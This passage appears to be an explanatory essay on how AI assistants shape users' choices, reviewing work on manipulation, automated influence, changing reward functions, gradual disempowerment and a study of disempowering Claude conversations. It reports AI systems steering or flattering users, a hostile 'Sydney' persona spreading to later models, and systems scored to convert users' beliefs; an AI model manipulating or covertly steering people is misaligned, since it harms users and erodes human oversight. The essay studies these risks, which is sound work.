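| The same company advises a saver who would be content with either plan | Probably not | No | Yes |

The last row is the hardest case for Tarsney's test, which assumes that the saver would endorse some particular choice given full information and time to think. In Slovic's experiments, people knew the exact odds and payoffs of every bet, but some still reversed their preferences depending on how he asked. An informed saver could likewise settle on Plan A after one fair presentation and Plan B after another. A push toward Plan A would then pass the test, because there is no single informed choice that it moves the saver away from, even though people without a settled preference are the easiest to push.

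Klenk's definition covers this case, but it also covers most commercials, since companies design them to sell and few care much about showing viewers reasons. Rathenau Instituut's *AI and manipulation* reports that he judges manipulation by the act, not its result, so he would also object to manipulating people into eating healthier food even if it helped them.

The two definitions may suit different purposes. A regulator deciding whether savers deserve compensation needs to know whether they ended up with something they would have rejected, which is Tarsney's test. A developer deciding what to reward in training can use Klenk's definition before anyone has been harmed, because a reward based only on sales does not depend on the reasons the system gives buyers.

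### Wrongs to individuals and power over many people

Both definitions are about what an influence does to one person. Claire Benn and Seth Lazar argue in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022), written before ChatGPT existed, that this leaves out much of the problem. They define automated influence as the use of AI to analyze people's data and then target them with ads, recommendations, news feeds, search results and other things meant to shape their behavior.

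Benn and Lazar distinguish interactional objections from structural ones, and apply the distinction to privacy, exploitation and manipulation. An interactional objection is that a practice wrongs particular people, who have a claim against it whatever anyone else thinks. Opponents of slavery, for example, could object in this way without first persuading others. A structural objection is about how a practice distributes power, knowledge and resources, or about small effects that add up to serious ones. Individuals have no claim to one particular distribution, so a community has to decide together what it wants.

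Benn and Lazar doubt the interactional objection about privacy, which holds that companies have no right to people's data or to what they infer from them. People and online services jointly produce data about behavior, so neither has an exclusive claim to them, and a company that legitimately knows some harmless facts about a person does no wrong merely by drawing a conclusion from those facts. Refusing to share data also helps very little, because a company might need data from only a fifth of its users to build a model that makes sensitive guesses about all of them. The structural objection is stronger. Profits from prediction encourage companies to record more and more of people's lives, until nobody can escape observation and society is less free and less equal.

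The exploitation complaint would be that users give up something precious for free services. Benn and Lazar compare users' data to a priceless jigsaw puzzle. Millions of people each own one piece, and many pieces are duplicates. One piece is worth almost nothing, and a collector who buys a full set still has to pay to assemble it, so no individual has much of a complaint about what they get in return. Users as a group do, because together they make the data valuable but have no say over the wealth, knowledge and power that companies get from it.

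Benn and Lazar count influence as manipulative if it undermines a person's ability to choose in ways that advance their own goals, for example by exploiting their emotions or biases. They think manipulation is worse when it was likely to succeed and when it leaves the person with a much worse choice. Online ads rarely change what anyone does, and the loss from buying one product instead of another is usually small, so most individuals have only a weak complaint about them.

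Benn and Lazar argue that a manipulative trick wrongs its victim less if it was unlikely to work. In their example, a manipulator tries the same unlikely trick on 25 people and it works on one. They think a failed attempt is nearly as wrong as a successful one with the same odds. So if the one success were as wrong as a trick that was sure to work, the 24 people it failed on would have almost as strong a complaint as the victim of a sure trick, which is implausible.

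These weak influences can still matter a great deal when added up. A company that raises each person's chance of voting one way by a fraction of a percentage point might swing a close election. Benn and Lazar call this stochastic manipulation, and they worry mainly about the power it gives a few people over whole populations. Even the suspicion of it does damage, because people have less reason to debate honestly with fellow citizens they believe are being controlled.

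Benn and Lazar conclude that the underlying problem is legitimacy. A few companies shape what millions of people see and choose, and their only claim to this power is that users consented. But one person's consent or refusal makes almost no difference, so it cannot justify the whole arrangement. The usual remedy would be a central authority that sets common rules. Companies in that role would have even more unaccountable power. Benn and Lazar think that giving governments the same access to people's digital lives would be worse still, and they offer no solution.

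Benn and Lazar's view that individuals have weak complaints depends on ads having weak effects, and assistants may have stronger ones. In the book experiment, a chatbot instructed to persuade often succeeded. By their test, influence that likely to succeed gives each person a stronger complaint than a banner ad does, although getting a different novel is a small loss. They also say that advertising sways people less when the stakes are high, but the Canadian portfolios suggest that high stakes may not protect people from advisers. An assistant that steered savers toward a bad plan could therefore wrong many of them individually, as well as give its company power over all of them. The structural objection would still apply even if the advice were excellent, provided the company answered to no one.

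### Whether users lose control

A popular version of the complaint is that people have no control over how technology influences them. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* (White, 2024) reconstructs this "control argument."

1. Stimuli such as notifications can capture people's attention automatically.
2. People cannot prevent this.
3. Apps, feeds and targeted ads capture attention in this way by design.
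4. It is harmful to keep losing control of one's attention.
5. So these technologies are harmful because they regularly make people lose control of their attention.

White rejects this picture of attention, in which people either direct their attention voluntarily or have it seized from outside. He cites recent psychology showing that attention also depends on people's past experience, moods and motives, which don't fit either category. People can also learn to ignore distractions. When banner ads first appeared in 1994, 44% of the people who saw them clicked, but the rate is now below 1%. He also points out that the argument would excuse almost anyone, including a parent who stares at a phone while their child wants attention.

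White still thinks automated influence does harm, and explains the harm with two ideas from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Value capture happens when a simple measure replaces a richer value. Someone who buys a fitness tracker to be healthier may come to care mainly about the number of steps, although health also depends on things like sleep and food. Value collapse follows when they stop paying attention to anything the measure leaves out. They could still look elsewhere, but they no longer have a reason to, so they never notice what is missing.

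White cites an experiment by Anderson and colleagues as evidence that values can guide attention in this way. People learned to associate a color with winning money, and the color later slowed them down in an unrelated search task, even though it no longer mattered. White admits that a laboratory task is not much like life online.

Something similar could happen to a saver who wants a comfortable old age. If the assistant always compares plans by their interest rate, the saver may start to treat the highest rate as the goal and stop asking when they will need the money. A bank's rate table could have the same effect, so the mechanism is not new. An assistant could instead ask what the money is for. Nobody seems to have tested which of these assistants do more often. If White is right, it is a mistake to judge each recommendation separately, because each could be harmless while the whole series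 narrows what the saver cares about.

### Good arguments from a few producers

McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, asks whether anything is wrong in the best case, when a company uses AI to give people genuine arguments for conclusions the company believes. He thinks AI is roughly as persuasive as people in many contexts, and that there are reasons to worry even if it never becomes much more persuasive.

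He doesn't think it is irrational to change one's mind because of an AI's arguments. Someone who responds to good reasons is doing what a rational person should, and few people can think through every issue alone. A very well-informed and trustworthy friend would be a better source than a chatbot, but few people have a friend like that for every subject.

McKenna worries most about who supplies the arguments people hear. Most disputes have good arguments on several sides, and people rely on one another to produce them. He calls this supply the "marketplace of arguments", and it works well when people hear a fair sample. A person usually needs time and effort to make an argument and get it heard, but a company with a powerful language model can produce enough arguments to make up for their lower quality. Very few companies can build such models, so those few could determine which arguments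 people hear, and even well-meaning ones could make the sample lopsided. McKenna compares chatbots to the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught people to argue for whatever they were paid to argue for.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim about who can build persuasive models, since small, freely available models did so well in the study of 19 models. McKenna's worry applies better to the companies that run popular assistants, because they already have an audience. The quantity of arguments is also not a problem in itself. A chatbot will supply arguments that eating meat is wrong and arguments that it is fine if asked for both, which could make the sample of arguments a person sees fairer. The sample becomes lopsided if the assistant volunteers only one side or if nobody asks for both.

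McKenna also doubts that ethical rules would settle whether AI persuasion is acceptable. A reasonable rule might allow it only if the conclusion is true, the arguments are balanced and the intentions are good. But suppose a health agency uses chatbots to encourage people to take a new vaccine. People who disagree about whether the vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks will also disagree about whether the chatbots follow the rule.

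### What stricter standards could cost

Defenders of AI advice can accept much of this and still deny that good advice becomes wrong when many people get it. If it is permissible to give one saver a true and relevant reason for choosing Plan A, giving the same reason to a million savers seems to be a million permissible acts. Governments already give everyone the same reasons not to smoke, and most people approve.

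This is convincing when the reasons are good and fairly chosen. Benn and Lazar could agree that such advice wrongs no one and still object to letting one company decide, without accountability, which reasons a million people hear. Because they would be objecting to the company's position, the remedy would be to strengthen its rivals, let outsiders test its assistant, or give the public some say over it. Making the assistant more reluctant to advise would do little to change the company's position.

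Reluctant assistants would also have a drawback, because many people, especially those with little to save, have no other adviser. An assistant can explain a lock-up or an early-withdrawal penalty to them at almost no cost. Klenk, too, notes that effective influence can do good, for example by helping people live more healthily.

Rules that protect people can also reduce their access to advice, as seems to have happened when Canada tightened its rules for advisers. Households that went without an adviser may not have lost much, given the fees, but people who lost access to a free AI assistant might lose more.

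In a made-up example, an assistant's advice leaves nine savers in ten €100 better off and the tenth €300 worse off. The average gain is €60, or €60 million for a million savers. Under a stricter standard, the assistant makes mistakes half as often, which raises the average gain to €80, but it refuses to advise half of the savers. The total gain falls to €40 million, although those who still get advice get better advice. The stricter standard could still be right if the people who would have been harmed have a stronger claim than those who would have been helped. It would be harder to defend if the savers refused advice were mostly poor.

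Tarsney tries to avoid this trade-off. He would let AI systems keep writing to people and have separate "defensive systems" add any missing information. Companies would also have to disclose which model produced a message, what instructions it had, and its full original output. The saver would still get the recommendation of Plan A, with a note about the withdrawal penalty and any instruction to promote the plan.

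Labels alone did little in the book experiment, but a note that supplies the missing facts gives a saver more useful information than the word "Sponsored". A system that writes such notes would itself choose which facts to add for millions of people, as Tarsney recognizes. He would accept a law requiring its use only with very strong assurance that its training was politically neutral. He also suggests that nonprofits could offer their own versions as browser add-ons, so that savers could choose whom to trust for a second opinion. That would not help people who never install one, and they may be the ones with nobody else to ask.

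## Whether the differences matter for AI safety

Disclosure rules and second opinions constrain an assistant from outside. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, hope to build models that need fewer such constraints because the models understand what people want. In a common method, people compare answers to the same request, and developers train a preference model to predict which answer people would choose. The developers then train the assistant to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

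When a user already has a preference, an assistant that understands it better should be safer. An agent that knows its user wants to keep their old photos won't delete them to free up space. If an agent does delete them, the user will complain, and the complaint is good evidence of a mistake because the user wanted the photos before the agent acted.

The saver choosing between Plan A and Plan B has fewer preferences for a model to understand. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to abstract values. The saver's wish for a comfortable old age belongs to the more lasting layers, and an assistant that knows about it can rule out a plan that would leave them short of money at 70. But if both plans would leave them with enough, there may be no further preference to discover, in which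 case the recommendation largely determines their choice.

### Why later satisfaction is weak evidence

The recommendation then helps create the preference the saver later uses to judge it. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments going back to the 1950s in which people who chose between two things came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Later research found that this happens most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain, as the saver's is.

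Suppose an assistant splits a million savers at random, recommending Plan A to half and Plan B to the other half. A year later, 85% of each group say they are happy with their plan. About 85% would also have been happy if it had recommended either plan to everyone. A developer couldn't tell from these ratings whether the assistant had weighed the plans carefully, chosen at random or favored a provider that paid for the mention. Similarly, readers in the book experiment valued their novels about equally whether or not a chatbot had steered them.

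Satisfaction ratings can still expose a bad option, since Plan B's ratings would also fall if its provider failed. But they are a poor way to find out whether an assistant has been steering people among options they would have accepted anyway.

### Which version of a person should judge

Most alignment methods represent a person's preferences with one fixed scoring rule, called a reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decision-making, so that the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. R_θ(a) is how highly a person in state θ rates the AI's action a. Because an action can change θ, a person can rate the same action differently before and after it.

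A system that aims for the highest total score over H steps therefore needs a rule for which state of mind does the scoring. Three of the possible totals are:

- before the influence: the sum of R_θ₀(a_t), using the person's initial state θ₀ at every step
- during it: the sum of R_θₜ(a_t), using the person's state at each step
- after it: the sum of R_θ_H(a_t), using the person's final state at every step

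Carroll and his co-authors illustrate the difference with a man called Bob. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or does nothing, which returns him to his original state. Bob originally rates each showing at −100, but once he is a believer he rates it at +100. Doing nothing throughout scores 0. The table gives the total for showing him conspiracy theories at every step.

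| Number of steps | Scored by Bob as he was before | Scored by Bob as he is at each step | Scored by Bob as he ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | −300 | +100 | +300 |

If Bob's original preferences count, the system should leave him alone. If his preferences at each moment count, converting him is better when there are at least three steps, because his approval after conversion outweighs his initial dislike. If his final preferences count, converting him is better even when there is only one step.

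Some existing systems roughly match the last two columns, if we simplify how their training works. A recommender trained on clicks learns from users as they are when they click. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary training on human ratings to the last column, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Bob's original preferences seem like the safe choice partly because of how the story begins. If he had started as a believer, a system serving his initial preferences would keep him one, and would pull him back if he lost interest. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system serving his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

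You also can't tell from the numbers which column is right. The same numbers could equally describe a child who hates piano practice until they can play, and many people would want a teacher to push that child. Carroll and colleagues also note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight scoring rules and finds that each could either reward influence people would object to or make the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious rule lets a system act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. In one of the paper's examples, only doing nothing passes. A tutor or therapist held to this rule might often be unable to help, because much of their job is changing people.

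The saver's case is different because the scoring rules don't conflict. Before any advice, the saver values both plans at 0. Suppose following a recommendation leads them to value the plan they chose at 10. Recommending either plan then scores 0 by the saver's original values and 10 by their later values. A company could steer every saver to whichever plan earns it more without lowering any of these scores. And if a good sales pitch left people valuing Plan A at 12, scoring by later values would favor Plan A for everyone because it was easier to make people like it.

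### Preferences about being influenced

A person with no view on savings plans may still have views on how an assistant should be allowed to influence their choice. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework represents such meta-preferences only indirectly. They suggest letting people score changes in their state of mind as well as the AI's actions. Bob could then object to a stream of videos making him a believer but accept good evidence changing his mind.

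Kanwal and Tran use meta-preferences to limit what a system may do. The system would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only in ways that meet five conditions.

| Limit | What it requires | What it could mean for the saver |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system must not set a person's wants, goals and values against each other beyond a set tolerance | No lock-up that stops them helping a daughter through college |
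| Reflective endorsement | At the end of the period, the person must not regret what happened beyond a set tolerance | They are not sorry about the plan five years on |
| Bounded influence | Preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone | Their appetite for risk does not swing in a week |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape the person's preferences must not grow | They do not come to believe that Plan B has a penalty it lacks |
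| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what a person wants, the more it must keep their options open | If their needs are unclear, Plan B looks better, because they can withdraw |

These limits together work better than any one of the three ways of scoring Bob. Once converted, Bob would be a contented believer with no regrets, so reflective endorsement alone would allow the system to convert him. The limits on influence and on factual error would probably prevent the conversion.

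They help the saver less. Empowerment under uncertainty gives a reason to prefer Plan B, even though Plan B's rate can fall. But if the assistant knows that the saver won't need the money soon, a gentle push toward either plan could pass all five tests. To apply bounded influence, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under a reference policy, and cap it at each step and in total. The caps apply to each person separately, so a system could push a million people slightly in the same direction without exceeding any cap.

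The measured influence also depends heavily on the choice of reference policy. Any recommendation moves the saver compared with no advice, but an assistant that pushes Plan A hard might count as having no influence compared with a clerk who earns a bonus on Plan A. Kanwal and Tran leave the reference, the caps and the measure of distance open, and they say their five limits are only one reasonable set.

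### How a leaning reaches everyone

An assistant's leaning, whether it emerged in training or its owner added it, reaches every user who asks, as when one assistant moved 100,000 of a million savers toward the same plan. A bank that wanted its clerks to favor Plan A would have to instruct thousands of people, some of whom would object, forget or talk to a journalist. An assistant's owner can change its instructions or training once, and only a few employees need to know.

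A model's leaning can outlast the model. Developers train new models partly on users' reactions, and people whose preferences an old model helped form will tend to approve of similar answers from the next one. Carroll and colleagues note that collecting fresh preferences doesn't necessarily fix this, since Bob the believer would ask for more of the same.

Models can also pass on habits to later ones through published text. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the actual harm as small,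 but the behavior could spread to the second company's model without anyone there intending it.

The leanings that matter most for safety may be those about AI itself. A leaning toward Plan A costs some savers money, but a leaning toward letting assistants decide more, or toward lighter rules for their owners, would affect whether people are willing to correct the assistant.

### What real conversations show

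In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, was undermining people's judgment. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgments that are not really their own, or leads them to act in ways that don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another graded the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. These grades were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but that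 is a loose test of agreement on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, though at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use.

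The researchers also found signs of harm that had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had apparently acted against their own values. Some had sent messages drafted by the AI to partners or relatives and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report a regret. The AI often agreed too readily with what users already suspected, but it seldom made things up. Users had usually asked for its verdict and rarely argued with it.

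Among over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted a false belief, but those in which users had acted against their values got much less. User ratings therefore reflected harms that people noticed, but not harms that had changed what people believed.

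Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would discourage such answers. They wrote 360 prompts meant to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and selected those the preference model scored highest. Stricter selection did not change the share of disempowering answers much. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the result gives little reason to expect training on this preference model to fix the problem by itself.

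Among the rated conversations, the share with disempowering potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was new models, a change in how people used them, or a change in who left ratings.

The study is much less informative about people with no settled preference. The researchers define values as deep principles, not preferences that apply only in specific situations. Their scale counts someone who asks for input but keeps the final say as a mild case at most, so a saver who asked about the plans and took Plan A would hardly register. The same is true of a million such savers, because the researchers graded each conversation separately. The low rates they found are reassuring about severe harm to individual Claude users, but they are not evidence against a mild leaning that affects everyone.

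### Losing influence by degrees

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and none of them can run without people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and about 60% of its output goes to workers. States that needed taxpayers and soldiers had reason to educate their citizens and give them rights.

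If AI systems did most of the work, governments and companies would have less need to keep people healthy, educated and content. Companies that profited from replacing workers could also spend the money on changing laws and public opinion, which would let them replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave people unable to get even basic necessities, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

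Assistants that shape choices matter for AI safety because they could weaken people's deliberate steering of companies and governments. Companies and governments learn what people want from purchases and votes. If a few companies' assistants help shape those wants, purchases and votes partly reflect the assistants' leanings. Culture has always shaped what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, but an idea that ruined its followers used to die out with them, whereas AI systems could keep spreading it.

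This argument is about a possible future and includes no measurements of how far the process has gone. Its more extreme versions require AI to replace most human work and judgment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Sharma and colleagues suggest that, before then, people working with AI could outcompete those without it while producing work that drifts away from what they value. The worry about assistants' leanings doesn't depend on any of this, since an assistant can influence people's choices without replacing anyone's work.

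### Testing and correcting one model

Optimists reply that an assistant is far easier to check than a sales force. A tester can ask about the two plans in thousands of fresh conversations. If the assistant has no leaning, it should recommend Plan A about half the time, with a standard error (the typical chance deviation) of 0.5/√n for n conversations. With 1,000 conversations the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a result of 60% would almost certainly not be due to chance. Detecting a result of 52% as reliably takes about 25,000 conversations. At the 5 cents each that Chen and colleagues estimated for running a chatbot, that would cost $1,250, much less than sending trained auditors to thousands of clerks.

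This is a real advantage, but such a test needs a baseline. An even split between the plans is right only if they suit equal numbers of people, and among savers with no prior preference there may be no right split. Testers can instead compare the assistant's recommendations with and without a sponsor's instruction, or before and after an update. This can reveal changes, but not a leaning that was there from the start. Tests with fresh accounts may also miss how the assistant treats users with months of history, and a model can treat a few people differently from everyone else, as the simulated therapist trained on user feedback did.

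Testing what happens in real use requires access to real conversations. Sharma and colleagues show that a company can examine more than a million conversations without staff reading them. They have published their prompts and grading rules, but outsiders would still need the data. The researchers themselves had to use rated conversations to study the trend, because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones only for a limited time.

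Once a company finds a problem, it can correct every copy of the model at once, which no bank can do with its clerks. According to Kulveit and colleagues, companies now usually adjust their public models to suppress behavior like Sydney's. But a company can also insert a leaning in one update, so this ability protects users only if the company wants to correct the model or someone can force it to. A correction also comes too late for savers who have already locked up their money in Plan A, and by then some of them will prefer that plan.

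### Rivals, experience and low stakes

Comparing rival assistants could expose their leanings. Sharma and colleagues expect rates of disempowerment to differ substantially between companies because their models behave differently, which supports this idea. But a second assistant may share the first one's leaning, and users can treat its agreement as confirmation. In some of the most severe conversations in the study, people who believed they had a cosmic mission often cited replies from other AI systems as proof. Rivals would be a better check if independent testers asked all of them the same questions and published the differences.

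People may also learn to discount what assistants tell them. *Tailored to you* cites evidence on both sides. In one study, people reported following an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. In another, people took an AI's moral advice less often when it justified the advice badly, so they were paying attention to the reasons. Paying attention to reasons does not help the saver much, because there are good reasons for either plan.

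Discounting the assistant's advice also reduces its influence without removing it. If savers learned to give the advice half as much weight, it would still push everyone the same way, but half as much. Learning to discount also takes time. Kulveit and colleagues expect societies to develop "cultural antibodies" against AI influence, as they slowly have against spam and online radicalization, but fear that the influence will change faster than people adapt. A saver who finds out only after five years that Plan A was a poor choice has few chances to learn from such mistakes.

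The remaining reply, which is largely right, is that most of these choices are minor and easy to reverse. Conversations about software, the subject people discussed most with Claude, had some of the lowest rates of disempowering potential, and a reader steered toward a dull novel can stop reading. Even a leaning that affects millions does little harm if each person loses only an evening.

Some choices are harder to undo, such as ending a relationship or locking up savings. People may also not want to undo a choice. Kanwal and Tran cite a meta-analysis confirming that having already put money into something makes people persist with it when they should stop, and someone who has grown to like the plan they chose sees no reason to reverse it. Other choices, such as votes, are minor for each person but important in total.

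Kanwal and Tran propose that requirements should grow with a system's influence. A system that affects people slightly and briefly could use a simple model of their preferences. One that stays with them, personalizes its answers or influences them strongly would need stronger guarantees. By that standard, a film recommender could stay much as it is, but an assistant that advises millions of people on pensions, health and elections would need outside testing whenever its owner changed it.
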